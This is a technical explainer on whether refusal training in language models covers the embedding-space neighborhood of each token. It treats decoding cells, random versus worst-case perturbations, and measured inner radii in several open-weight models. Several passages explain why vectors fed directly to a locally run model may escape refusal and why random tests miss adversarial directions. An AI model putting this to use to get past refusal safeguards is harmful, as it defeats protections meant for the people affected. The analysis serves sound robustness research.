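# How much of a token's embedding neighborhood safety training covers

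## Tokens, cells and what "covered" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and represents each token as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The possible vectors fill a continuous space, but text reaches only isolated points in it, one for each token in the model's vocabulary. Developers teach models to decline harmful requests by training them on text, so this training also uses only those points. But someone who runs a model on their own computer can feed it any vector, including one close to a token's point but not on it. Whether the model still declines there depends on how well the training generalizes. The answer depends a good deal on how close counts as "near" and on whether the model must refuse at most of the points within that distance or at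 all of them.

### From text to vectors

A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and gives each one an integer. The model uses that integer as a row number in its embedding table, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. The row it copies out is the token embedding. These tables are large. *LLaCO* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a text generator that works directly with such vectors, analyzes a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, or more than 500 million in total.

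The vectors then enter the first layer, and the model does not use the integers again. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, writes the input at position i as the token embedding plus a vector that encodes the position. Each layer computes corrections, partly from the vectors at other positions, and adds them to this sum.

An ordinary model looks up a vector for each token, but it has no step that works out which token an input vector stands for. According to the documentation of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, a model can process vectors outside its vocabulary's embeddings. NVIDIA says that in its own serving software, a text prompt goes through the tokenizer and the embedding layer to the network, while a prompt that arrives as vectors skips both steps after a format check of its encoding and size. A vector halfway between two tokens'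 embeddings can pass that check.

Models turn vectors into tokens only when they produce text. The last layer takes the dot product of the model's final vector with one stored vector per token, then converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token. In many models these stored vectors are the rows of the embedding table, but even then the model never converts its input vectors into tokens this way.

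### What refusal training optimizes

Refusal training is fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give its usual objective as a weighted sum of two losses:

L = α · Σ ℓ(harmful query, refusal) + (1 − α) · Σ ℓ(benign query, helpful answer)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and a larger value favors refusal over general helpfulness. In supervised training the loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives high probability to each successive token of the target answer. Even a small amount of refusal data can have an effect. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which about 5% of the training pairs were refusals and the trained model answered roughly 95% of toxic prompts safely.

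Large developers have added reinforcement learning to this. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes the method behind GPT-5. The model is first trained on supervised examples, then by reinforcement learning, in which each reply receives the reward r = h · s, where h scores helpfulness and s scores safety, both between 0 and 1. A fully unsafe reply gets zero reward however helpful it is. A partial answer that stays within policy can get a high reward, so for such a model "refuses" has to include these answers.

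In both methods the prompt is text, and it affects the loss only through its token embeddings. With a vocabulary of 130,000, there are around 10¹⁰² possible prompts of 20 tokens, but they are separate points. Amini, Du and Cotterell (2023) state in *Structured Voronoi Sampling* that any language model, viewed as a probability distribution over vectors, puts positive probability on a countable set and zero everywhere else. A countable set has zero volume. (Computers round numbers, so strictly speaking the space is a very fine grid, and the embeddings are a vanishing share of it.) The training loss therefore contains no term for any vector off these points, and if the model refuses there, it does so by generalization.

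Refusal generalizes from one text to another. Xue and colleagues removed the harmful content from harmful training queries to make harmless look-alikes, then reworded those in three steps, each further from the original. A Llama 3 model with its safety training stripped out refused about 4% of the look-alikes. After supervised refusal training with α = 0.2, it refused 71% of them and 45% of the most distant rewordings. Refusal therefore spread beyond the training data but weakened with distance. That distance is in wording and meaning, between texts that all consist of exact token embeddings. It's not obvious that refusal generalizes in the same way when the vectors themselves are shifted.

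A transformer's output probabilities change continuously with its input vectors. So if refusal is clearly more likely than compliance at a given prompt, it is also more likely throughout some region around that prompt. Neither continuity nor the training loss sets a minimum size for that region.

### Reading a vector back as a token

Comparing that region with a token's neighborhood requires a border for the neighborhood. A natural choice is to include every vector that still decodes to the token. The model does not decode its input vectors into tokens, so the decoding rule has to come from outside it, either from an analyst who wants to describe a vector in words or from a checker that inspects vectors before the model receives them. A token's cell is the set of vectors that the chosen rule maps to that token, and an in-cell perturbation is a change to an embedding that leaves the decoded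 token unchanged.

Researchers have used different rules to decide which token is closest to a vector, mostly while studying soft prompts, which are sequences of freely chosen vectors given to a model in place of token embeddings. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) used cosine similarity to find the tokens nearest to its learned vectors. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, used the largest dot product and called it one possible method. Amini and colleagues used Euclidean distance. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) averages the squared distance from each vector to its closest token, using whichever metric the analyst prefers. The average is zero when every vector is a token embedding.

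All three rules compare the vector x with each token embedding e through the dot product x·e and differ only in how they correct for the length ‖e‖. The Euclidean rule picks the token with the smallest distance to x. Since ‖x − e‖² = ‖x‖² − 2x·e + ‖e‖² and ‖x‖² is the same for every token, this is the token with the largest x·e − ½‖e‖².

| Decoding rule | Score to maximize | Shape of the cell |
|---|---|---|
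| Smallest Euclidean distance | x·e − ½‖e‖² | Region with flat faces, each halfway to a neighbor |
| Largest cosine | x·e / ‖e‖ | Cone from the origin, around e |
| Largest dot product | x·e | Cone from the origin, which may exclude e or be empty |

If all embeddings have the same length, the corrections make no difference and the rules agree, as Ram and Gray (2012) showed in *Maximum Inner-Product Search using Tree Data-structures*. Mabrok derives the match between the dot-product rule and the nearest-neighbor rule for embeddings of equal length, but leaves the equal-length requirement out of the formal definition of a token's region.

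A Euclidean cell is also called a Voronoi cell. Bruch (2024), in *Foundations of Vector Retrieval*, describes it as an intersection of half-spaces. Each half-space is the token's side of the plane that perpendicularly bisects the line between it and another token. The closest face is halfway to the token's nearest neighbor, and the distance to that face is the cell's inner radius. Any shift shorter than this radius, in any direction, leaves the token unchanged.

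The cosine rule depends only on direction, so if x lies in a cell, every positive multiple of x does too, and the cell is an unbounded cone from the origin. Under the Euclidean rule, shrinking a vector can change which token it is assigned to, because x·e shrinks while the term ½‖e‖² stays fixed. Jia and colleagues prove that a token embedding, scaled down far enough, is always assigned to some token with a shorter embedding if the table has one, even though its direction hasn't changed. They regard such switches as spurious and prefer the cosine rule for that reason.

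The dot-product cells are cones too, but they may not contain their own tokens. If one embedding points the same way as another and is twice as long, its dot product with the shorter one is twice the shorter one's dot product with itself, so the shorter token doesn't decode to itself. Bruch proves that, under the idealized assumption that all coordinates are independent draws from a distribution with mean zero, the chance that a vector is its own best match approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows. In his tests on real collections of vectors, this held for some and failed for others, so one has to check each embedding table.

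### An example with three tokens

Suppose a plane contains three token embeddings, A at (2, 0), B at (4, 3) and C at (0, 1). Their lengths are 2, 5 and 1.

Under the Euclidean rule, the cell of A consists of the points (x₁, x₂) with 4x₁ − 2x₂ ≥ 3 and 4x₁ + 6x₂ ≤ 21. Equality in the first gives the face toward C, which passes through the midpoint (1, 0.5), and equality in the second gives the face toward B, which passes through the midpoint (3, 1.5). C is the nearest neighbor, at distance √5, so the inner radius is half that distance, about 1.12.

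The cosine rule uses only the angles. A points along the horizontal axis, B points 36.9° above it and C points straight up. The cell of A runs clockwise from 18.4° above the axis, which is halfway from A to B, to 135° below it, which is halfway from A to C going clockwise.

At A's embedding, the dot product scores A at 4 and B at 8, so the embedding decodes to B. A still has a cell, a cone between 33.7° and 116.6° below the axis, but A's embedding lies outside it.

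| Vector | Euclidean | Cosine | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), the embedding of A | A | A | B |
| (0.5, 0), A shrunk to a quarter | C | A | B |
| (6, 0), A stretched to three times its length | B | A | B |
| (0, 1), the embedding of C | C | C | B |
| (1, −2) | A | A | A |

Each of the three rules decodes the shrunken vector (0.5, 0) to a different token. On the way from A to the origin, the Euclidean rule switches to C at three eighths of A's length, as Jia and colleagues' formula gives for this pair.

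A fourth token D at (2, 1) would have an empty dot-product cell, meaning that no vector decodes to it. D is a weighted average of half A and a quarter each of B and C, so its dot product with any vector is the same weighted average of their dot products and can never exceed the largest of them. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) looked for such tokens in the output layers of 150 models, where the dot product actually selects the next token. It found some in 13 models, all translation systems, and mostly among rare and noisy vocabulary entries. Under the Euclidean and cosine rules, every token has a nonempty cell as long as no two embeddings coincide or, for cosine, point in the same direction.

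### What it can mean for a cell to be covered

Coverage is how far refusal holds within a cell, for a prompt the model should refuse. The word can mean at least three things.

Coverage at trained-on points means the model refuses when it receives the exact token embeddings of its training prompts. Refusal training optimizes this directly. Ordinary safety tests go a little further by using new prompts, but those prompts are also text, so they still consist of exact token embeddings.

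To measure coverage at random points, one draws vectors from the cell at random and counts how often the model refuses. The result depends on how one draws them. Cones and the outermost Euclidean cells are infinitely large, so one can't draw a uniformly random point from them without first cutting them off somewhere. Amini and colleagues do that by restricting all cells to a bounded set. More often, researchers add random noise of a stated size to the embedding. For example, *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026), a study of text prediction rather than refusal, shifted every token embedding by independent Gaussian noise and, in a second test, along one random direction shared by all tokens.

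Worst-case coverage means the model refuses at every point in the cell, or at every point within a stated distance of the embedding.

A model can do very well at random points and still fail in the worst case. Part of the reason is that a thousand refusals in a thousand draws are compatible with a small region of compliance that every draw missed. High dimension makes the gap much wider. Let m be the margin by which the model prefers refusing to complying, and let g be the gradient of m with respect to the input vectors. A small shift δ changes m by about g·δ. If δ points directly against g, the margin falls by ‖g‖‖δ‖. If δ points in a random direction, the margin typically changes by around ‖g‖‖δ‖/√D, where D is the number of coordinates, and half of the time it rises. For one token with 4,096 coordinates, √D is 64. For a prompt of 20 tokens it is about 286, so a random shift typically has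 to be 286 times as long as a shift in the worst direction to change the margin by the same amount. The estimate holds only while the margin is close to linear, but it explains why random testing is a poor guide to what a deliberate search will find. Such searches do find unusual points, such as the soft prompts that Khashabi and colleagues trained, which performed one task while decoding almost word for word to an unrelated text.

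Under the Euclidean rule, a prompt of n tokens lies in a product of n cells, one per position, and it decodes to the same text exactly when each vector stays in its own cell. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses these product regions to divide up a space of prompts, where ties on the borders have probability zero. The other two rules give products of cones. If independent noise leaves each token unchanged with probability 0.99, a prompt of 100 tokens stays unchanged only 37% of the time. Unlike decoding, refusal can't be determined separately at each position, because the layers mix all the vectors. A model might refuse when any single vector moves anywhere within its cell but comply when several move at once, so testing one token at a time can't establish worst-case coverage of a prompt, which is a claim about the whole product.

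## What geometry predicts: near faces, distant random exits and tiny volumes

A cell extends much farther from its token embedding in some directions than in others. The nearest face is usually less than one embedding length away, but random noise has to be about fourteen embedding lengths long before half of the noisy vectors decode to another token. Both distances follow from the angles between embeddings.

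### The nearest face

The inner radius is half the distance from an embedding to its nearest neighbor, so it depends on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them.

Suppose that an embedding and its nearest neighbor both have length ℓ and that the cosine of the angle between them is a. Their squared distance is ℓ² + ℓ² − 2aℓ² = 2ℓ²(1 − a), and half the distance is

inner radius = ℓ · √((1 − a)/2)

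At a = 0, when the two are at right angles, this distance is 0.71 ℓ. It falls to 0.5 ℓ at a = 0.5 and 0.22 ℓ at a = 0.9. A large vocabulary can't reach 0.71 ℓ for every token, because at most 8,192 directions in 4,096 dimensions can all be at right angles or more to each other. But randomly placed embeddings come close. With 130,000 of them, the nearest neighbor typically has a cosine of about 0.07, which gives 0.68 ℓ.

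Some text generators give all embeddings the same length. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (Jiang, Zang and Yu, 2026), for example, rescales every embedding to length √d, where d is the number of dimensions. In tables where lengths vary, the distance to a face also depends on the neighbor's length. If a neighbor is very short and at right angles to the embedding, the Euclidean face is about half the embedding's length away, because the midpoint between the two is about halfway from the embedding to the origin.

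Under the cosine rule, the formula holds for embeddings of any length. The face between two cones is a plane through the origin that bisects the angle θ between the embeddings. The distance from an embedding of length ℓ to this plane is ℓ sin(θ/2) = ℓ√((1 − a)/2).

### How far a random shift can go

Jia and colleagues work out when noise changes the token by comparing the original token with each competitor in turn. In the simplest case, the noisy vector is

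x = e + κ‖e‖z

where z is Gaussian noise with variance 1/d in each coordinate. In 4,096 dimensions the length of z is almost always within a few percent of 1, so κ is the relative noise size, the length of the noise divided by the length of the embedding. Let u be the direction of the original embedding, v the direction of a competitor's embedding and a the cosine between them. Under the cosine rule, the competitor overtakes when

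κ · (z·v − z·u) > 1 − a

The right side is the original token's initial lead, and the bracket on the left is the advantage that the noise gives the competitor. Dividing the right side by the bracket gives the competition threshold, the κ at which this competitor overtakes the original token. If the bracket is negative or zero, the competitor never overtakes it. The decoded token changes at the smallest threshold among all competitors.

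The inner radius is a special case of this. A shift of length 1 helps the competitor most when it points from u to v. The advantage is then √(2(1 − a)), and the threshold is √((1 − a)/2).

For random noise the advantage is normally distributed with mean zero and variance 2(1 − a)/d. The probability that one particular competitor is ahead is therefore

p = Φ̄( √(d(1 − a)/2) / κ )

where Φ̄(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2025), in *CANDI*, derive the Euclidean counterpart for embeddings of any length. In both versions the argument of Φ̄ is the distance to the competitor's face divided by the standard deviation of the noise along one direction. With d = 4,096 and a = 0, that face is 45 standard deviations away at κ = 1. At κ = 10 it is 4.5 standard deviations away, and the chance of crossing it is about 3 in a million. For a competitor with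 cosine 0.9, the chance at κ = 10 is about 8%.

There are about 130,000 competitors, and the chance that at least one overtakes is at most the sum of their separate chances. This is the union bound. For embeddings at right angles, it guarantees that the token changes less than 10% of the time up to κ = 9.4. More generally, if no competitor's cosine exceeds a, the guaranteed noise size for a failure chance δ and a vocabulary of V tokens is roughly

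κ ≈ √( d(1 − a) / (4 ln((V − 1)/δ)) )

Doubling the dimension raises it by 41%, while doubling the vocabulary lowers it by only about 2%.

The union bound is loose because competitors tend to overtake the original token together. All the comparisons share the term z·u, so when the noise points away from the original embedding, dozens or hundreds of competitors can overtake at once, and when it points toward the embedding, usually none do. At κ = 14.4 the expected number of competitors ahead is about 110, yet around half of the noisy vectors still decode to the original token. Pynadath and colleagues treat the comparisons as independent, which would put the halfway point near κ = 10 for this vocabulary. They support this assumption with simulations in which noise changed the decoded token about as often for embeddings from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as for random vectors of similar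 scale. This is good evidence that learned embeddings behave like random ones, but it doesn't establish independence, because comparisons between random vectors share the same term.

Jia and colleagues deal with the shared term by splitting the noise into its component along u and the rest. For embeddings at right angles, the token then stays the same as long as the largest of V − 1 standard normal variables, one per competitor, is no more than √d/κ + Y, where Y is another standard normal variable that stands for the noise along u. With so many competitors, the largest value varies little around its expectation m, so

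P(token unchanged) ≈ Φ(√d/κ − m)

where Φ = 1 − Φ̄. This is one half when κ ≈ √d/m. For 130,067 competitors, m is about 4.44, and with √d = 64 the half-retention size is κ ≈ 14.4. (The textbook approximation m ≈ √(2 ln(V − 1)) gives 4.85, which would make it 13.2.)

To test this, Jia and colleagues used the embedding table of Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-8B, the pretrained language model on which they built their generator. They picked 4,096 tokens at random, drew 128 noise vectors for each and ranked the whole vocabulary by cosine for each of the 524,288 results. Half-retention came at κ = 14.2. They fitted nothing to the data. A more detailed prediction that uses the actual cosines instead of zero gave 13.9, about as far below the measured value as the simpler prediction was above it.

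In a second sample from the same table, they compared the union bound, again with the actual cosines, with the noise size at which a given share of the vectors had changed token:

| Share decoding to another token | κ from the union bound | κ measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| 5% | 9.0 | 10.2 |
| 10% | 9.3 | 10.9 |
| 20% | 9.5 | 11.8 |

These are averages over tokens drawn evenly from the vocabulary, and a token with a very close neighbor changes much sooner. Jia and colleagues caution that some of their conclusions rely on nearly orthogonal embeddings and may not hold for other geometries or kinds of noise.

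*Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows* (Deschenaux and Gulcehre, 2026) finds a similar scale in the opposite direction, when a random vector is rotated toward a token embedding. If the embeddings are random directions, with 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 tokens, the vector has to cover only about 5.4% of the arc before it decodes to that token with 90% probability.

### Why random shifts miss the faces

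For embeddings at right angles, the random distance is about 20 times the inner radius (14.4 against 0.71 embedding lengths). The ratio is larger in the Nemotron table because its tokens have closer neighbors. A token's largest cosine with any other token averages 0.35 there. At that value, the inner radius is 0.57 embedding lengths, and the random distance of 14.2 is 25 times as large.

The ratio is so large because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand. The cosine between the two is typically around 1/√d, or 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions, which puts them less than one degree from a right angle. Nearly all of a random shift therefore runs parallel to any particular face. If the cell had only one face, a random shift would typically have to be about 64 times as long as the direct one to cross it. But the cell can have as many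 as 130,000 faces, and a random shift leaves through whichever one it reaches first, so the ratio falls to √(2d)/m, or about 20.

By the time half of the tokens have changed, the vectors are almost pure noise. At κ = 14.2, a noisy vector typically has a cosine of only 0.07 with its own token's embedding, an angle of 86 degrees. It can still decode to that token because its cosine with every other embedding may be even lower.

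Real embeddings often share a common direction, which brings them closer together. Jia and colleagues show that if this direction accounts for the same share ρ of every embedding's squared length, all competition thresholds shrink by the factor √(1 − ρ). The inner radius shrinks by the same factor, so the ratio between the two distances doesn't change.

### Volume in 4,096 dimensions

In high dimensions, the fraction of a cell's volume in which the model refuses is a very poor summary of coverage.

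The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to its radius raised to the power d. In 4,096 dimensions, halving the radius leaves 2⁻⁴⁰⁹⁶ of the volume, or about 10⁻¹²³³. Nearly two thirds of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 0.025% of its radius.

The ball inside a cell whose radius is the inner radius extends 0.71 embedding lengths from its center for a neighbor at right angles. Suppose a model refuses everywhere within half that radius and complies in the rest of the ball. It then refuses in almost none of the ball's volume, yet no shift shorter than 0.35 embedding lengths in any direction makes it comply. That might be all the protection a developer wants.

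The opposite mistake, judging the ball safe when the model complies close to its center, is more dangerous. Suppose the model complies only beyond a flat boundary that cuts across the ball halfway from the center to the surface. That region takes up about 10⁻²⁵⁸ of the ball, so the refusal rate by volume is almost exactly 100% and no feasible number of random draws would find an exception. But a shift of 0.35 embedding lengths from the center straight toward the boundary reaches the region where the model complies.

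Points drawn uniformly from a ball almost all lie close to its surface, and Gaussian noise of relative size κ lands in a thin shell at about that distance. A refusal rate measured with such noise therefore describes only one distance, and a test needs several noise sizes to show where refusal starts to weaken. The volume fraction is even less informative if the region extends to the distance at which half of random shifts change the token, because the ball within the inner radius fills less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ of that larger ball's volume.

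### Shifts across a whole prompt

Someone who supplies a prompt's vectors can shift all of them at once. If each of n vectors moves by a distance ε, the total shift has length √(ε² + … + ε²) = ε√n, which is about 4.5ε for 20 tokens and 10ε for 100. If ε is a tenth of an embedding length, a 100-token prompt moves by one embedding length in total. This is more than the inner radius of 0.71, but each vector has moved only a seventh of the distance to its nearest face, so the text decodes unchanged.

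In continuous adversarial training, the training radius limits how far each token's vector can move. A limit on the total movement across all tokens is a different condition. If that total were one embedding length, an attacker could use all of it on one token and push its vector out of its cell.

The factor √n also appears in the linear estimate of the refusal margin. If the gradient is equally strong at every position and each vector moves by ε in the direction that lowers the margin most, the margin falls by ε√n times the length of the full gradient. If the directions are random, the typical change is only ε/√d times the gradient's length, because the effect of the longer total shift cancels with that of the larger number of coordinates.

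A long prompt can take nearly as much random noise per token as a short one and still decode to the same text. For embeddings at right angles, the union bound guarantees a 90% chance that a single token stays unchanged at noise sizes up to κ = 9.4. The same guarantee for all 100 tokens of a prompt requires lowering κ only to about 8.0. By contrast, the worst-case push on the model is ten times as large for the 100-token prompt as for a single token, given a gradient of the same total length.

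A network's sensitivity to a total shift may also depend on the prompt length n. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) measured the sensitivity of self-attention, the operation in each layer that combines information from different positions. It grew roughly as n^(1/4) on real text and as √n, the fastest rate possible in theory, on inputs built to be difficult. For small ε, multiplying these rates by a total shift of ε√n gives a limit on the change in one attention layer's output that grows as n^(3/4) on real text and as n on the difficult inputs. The actual change can be far smaller. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that no single sensitivity constant works for every input to standard self-attention when the input vectors can be arbitrarily large.

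### From decoding to refusal

The cells depend only on the embedding table and the decoding rule, while refusal also depends on all the layers after the table. A developer can freeze the table and retrain those layers, as Jia and colleagues did to build their generator. If someone trained refusal in or out of a model this way, every cell would keep its shape. Any calculation from the embedding table alone would give the same result before and after the training, so it can't measure how much of a cell refusal covers.

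A vector that decodes to a token may also affect the model very differently from the token itself. Jia and colleagues report that feeding their continuous vectors directly into the pretrained model causes a severe distribution shift, with inputs very unlike those it was trained on. They added an adapter that replaces each vector with a weighted average of token embeddings. Without such an adapter, an ordinary model given a vector far out in a cell may well produce garbled text rather than a refusal or useful help.

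Some properties of the boundary between refusal and compliance can be derived from assumptions about its shape. The linear estimate of the refusal margin gives a √d ratio between random and worst-case shifts. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that this ratio holds for any classifier with flat boundaries. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) found the same scaling with two common kinds of noise for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights. The 2016 paper also considered searching for the worst direction within a randomly chosen subspace. If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, the smallest shift that crosses the boundary is only about 10 times the shortest one in the full space. Even a heavily restricted search can therefore find much smaller harmful shifts than random testing does.

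Fawzi and colleagues' result extends to curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the boundary's radius of curvature has to be more than 20,000 times the distance to the boundary. They found that image classifiers still matched their estimates well, but this doesn't establish how a language model's refusal boundary curves. The result also gives only the ratio between the random and the shortest shift, so even a perfectly flat boundary could lie at any distance from the embedding. If the shortest shift that ends refusal were 0.01 embedding lengths, a typical random shift would have to be about 0.64 embedding lengths to end it.

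Researchers can prove how a model behaves in a neighborhood by analyzing the network itself, but such proofs have covered only a small part of the distance to the next token. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends findings about a model's inner workings from single inputs to small regions around them. In BERT-tiny, a very small language model with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, it allows each coordinate to change by 0.001 to 0.002. The median distance from a token to its nearest neighbor, measured by the largest difference in any coordinate, is 0.106. At that distance, the regions extend 1–2% of the way to the neighboring token, or 2–4% of the way to the midpoint.

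## Measured embedding tables: cell sizes and anisotropy

In current open-weight models, the nearest face of a typical cell is roughly 0.5 to 0.6 embedding lengths from the token embedding. This estimate is based on the angles between embeddings, which Jia and colleagues measured in eight models. They ignored the embeddings' lengths, which can lower the figure somewhat. A direction that all embeddings share can also make cells smaller, but by less than 2% in these eight tables.

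### Eight input tables

For each model, Jia and colleagues picked 4,096 tokens at random and computed the cosine between each one's embedding and every other eligible embedding in the table. Four of the models generate text from left to right, and the other four (Dream, Nemotron and the two LLaDA models) are diffusion language models, which fill in many positions at once and then refine them.

| Model | Mean cosine, all pairs | Nearest neighbor: mean | 50th percentile | 90th | 99th | Inner radius at the mean | Inner radius at the 99th percentile |
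|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Dream-v0-Instruct-7B | 0.017 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.016 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-8B | 0.027 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
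| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 0.030 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| LLaDA2.0-mini | 0.020 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B-Instruct | 0.023 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The last two columns convert the cosines into inner radii, measured in embedding lengths, assuming all embeddings in a table are equally long. About 1% of Llama's tokens have a neighbor with a cosine above 0.68, so the nearest face of their cell is less than 0.40 embedding lengths away. For randomly placed embeddings in 4,096 dimensions, the typical inner radius would be about 0.68.

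The average cosine over all pairs is a poor guide to the distance to a cell's nearest face. In the Llama table, 99.9% of pairs have a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1, as random vectors would. But each token has, on average, 1.8 neighbors with a cosine above 0.3, and these determine the cell's inner radius. In the Moonlight table, the average is 12 such neighbors.

A token's close neighbors are often other spellings of the same word. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) looked up the nearest neighbors of probe words in six models with 135 million to 671 billion parameters, after subtracting the average embedding. The neighbors of "run" were mostly "run" with a capital letter, a leading space or a leading punctuation mark. In DeepSeek-V3-Base, "running", "runner" and "ran" were not among them. For such words, moving the vector through the nearest face of its cell changes the decoded token but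 hardly changes what a reader understands. The region in which a vector decodes to some spelling of the same word is therefore larger than the cell.

Jia and colleagues left out special tokens, rows with no tokenizer entry, and rows with near-zero length. Special tokens include the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, so nearly every chat prompt contains tokens whose cells they didn't measure. They also sampled tokens uniformly from the vocabulary, which gives a rare word fragment as much weight as "the".

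Refusal training probably has little effect on any of these figures, so a model that refuses should have nearly the same cells as its base model. DeepSeek made its model in the table by further training the base version of Qwen3-8B, and its cosines are within 0.01 of those of Alibaba's own Qwen3-8B. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) compares cosines between the same 20,000 tokens in different models. For Llama 3 models before and after instruction tuning, the correlation was always close to 1.

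The cells of one model predict those of a larger or smaller one less reliably. Lee and colleagues found low correlations between the input tables of different sizes of untied Llama 3 models, which use separate matrices for reading and predicting tokens. However, most tokens could be approximated by nearly the same weighted average of their ten nearest neighbors in each model. One possible explanation is that the same tokens are close together in each model, while the cosines of the many unrelated pairs are mostly noise.

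### How much the lengths matter

The survey's cosines limit how far unequal lengths can reduce the inner radius. Suppose a token embedding has length ℓ and a neighbor with cosine a is r times as long. The face between them is then at distance

(ℓ/2) · √(1 + r² − 2ar)

For positive a, this is smallest at r = a, where it equals (ℓ/2)√(1 − a²). For a neighbor at a negative cosine, it never falls below ℓ/2. So if a is a token's largest cosine with any other token, its inner radius is at least (ℓ/2)√(1 − a²), whatever the lengths. For the median Llama token, this lower bound is 0.47 embedding lengths, compared with 0.58 if all lengths were equal. At Llama's 99th percentile, it is 0.37 instead of 0.40.

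The minimum covers only the tokens in the survey. A row of length zero puts a face of every token's Euclidean cell halfway between that token and the origin. If such rows count as tokens, no inner radius can exceed 0.5 embedding lengths, and Qwen's typical 0.62 would fall to 0.5. Jia and colleagues also dropped near-zero rows from the Nemotron vocabulary before their noise tests.

Ordinary tokens can have a milder version of this effect. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, searched five models for hubs, defined as tokens among the ten nearest neighbors of at least 100 others. By Euclidean distance, the hubs were mostly junk, such as long runs of spaces and made-up placeholder words. In high dimensions, a vector slightly closer to the average than the rest can become a near neighbor of many others. Using cosines, they still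 found many hubs in every model except OLMo. The nearest face of a cell may therefore belong to a junk token rather than another spelling, particularly under the Euclidean rule.

Nielsen and colleagues also plotted the Euclidean distances between all tokens. In Pythia and OPT there was a gap between zero and the smallest distances. In Llama, Mistral and OLMo the distances went down to zero, so some tokens have almost no inner radius. A 99th percentile leaves out the worst 1% of tokens, which may be the ones that training barely touched. Nielsen and colleagues measured the output matrix, but they expect similar trends in the input table.

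Comparing cells with a training radius or a noise size stated in absolute units requires the actual lengths. The published figures are mostly for small or older models:

- *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) gives an average of 1.41, with a standard deviation of 0.19, for the valid tokens of BERT, a model from 2018.
- *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) puts most input embeddings of the untied OLMo-1B between 0.8 and 1.0 after 20 billion tokens of training.
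- The results in Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, imply averages between 1.2 and 2.6 for tied models, which use one matrix for both input and output, with 125 million to 2.6 billion parameters.

If embedding lengths in the Llama table varied as little as in OLMo-1B, the cell face toward a neighbor at the mean cosine of 0.34 would be 0.52 to 0.66 embedding lengths away. In the tied models of Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, frequent tokens tended to have shorter embeddings, so rare tokens are more likely to have neighbors shorter than themselves, which brings their cell faces closer relative to their own length. Anyone with the weights of Llama, Qwen and the other surveyed models can compute the lengths and nearest Euclidean distances, which can't be derived from the survey's cosines alone.

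### What a shared direction does to a cell

Anisotropy is the tendency of vectors to share a common direction instead of spreading evenly. Jia and colleagues model it by writing the direction of each embedding as

u_j = √ρ · c + √(1 − ρ) · v_j

Here c is a unit vector common to all tokens, v_j is a unit vector at right angles to c that belongs to token j, and ρ is the share of the squared length that lies along c. For any two tokens,

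1 − u_i·u_j = (1 − ρ)(1 − v_i·v_j)

The inner radius is proportional to the square root of the left side, so the shared direction multiplies it by √(1 − ρ). The competition threshold, which is the distance at which random noise z changes the token, is multiplied by the same factor. This threshold is the original token's lead, 1 − u_i·u_j, divided by the advantage the noise gives a competitor, z·u_j − z·u_i. The lead is multiplied by 1 − ρ, but the advantage is multiplied by only √(1 − ρ), because the shared part cancels and leaves √(1 − ρ)(z·v_j − z·v_i).

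If the vectors v_j are nearly orthogonal to one another on average, ρ is about equal to the mean cosine over all pairs of embeddings. This mean is 0.016 to 0.030 in the eight surveyed tables, which reduces both distances by 0.8% to 1.5%. At ρ = 0.5 the reduction would be 29%. The scaling is exact only when every embedding has the same ρ.

Adding one fixed vector to every embedding moves all the Euclidean cells together without changing their shapes or sizes. But if that vector makes the embeddings longer, the cells become smaller relative to the embeddings' length. Noise of a fixed relative size κ is then more likely to change the token, while noise of a fixed absolute size is not.

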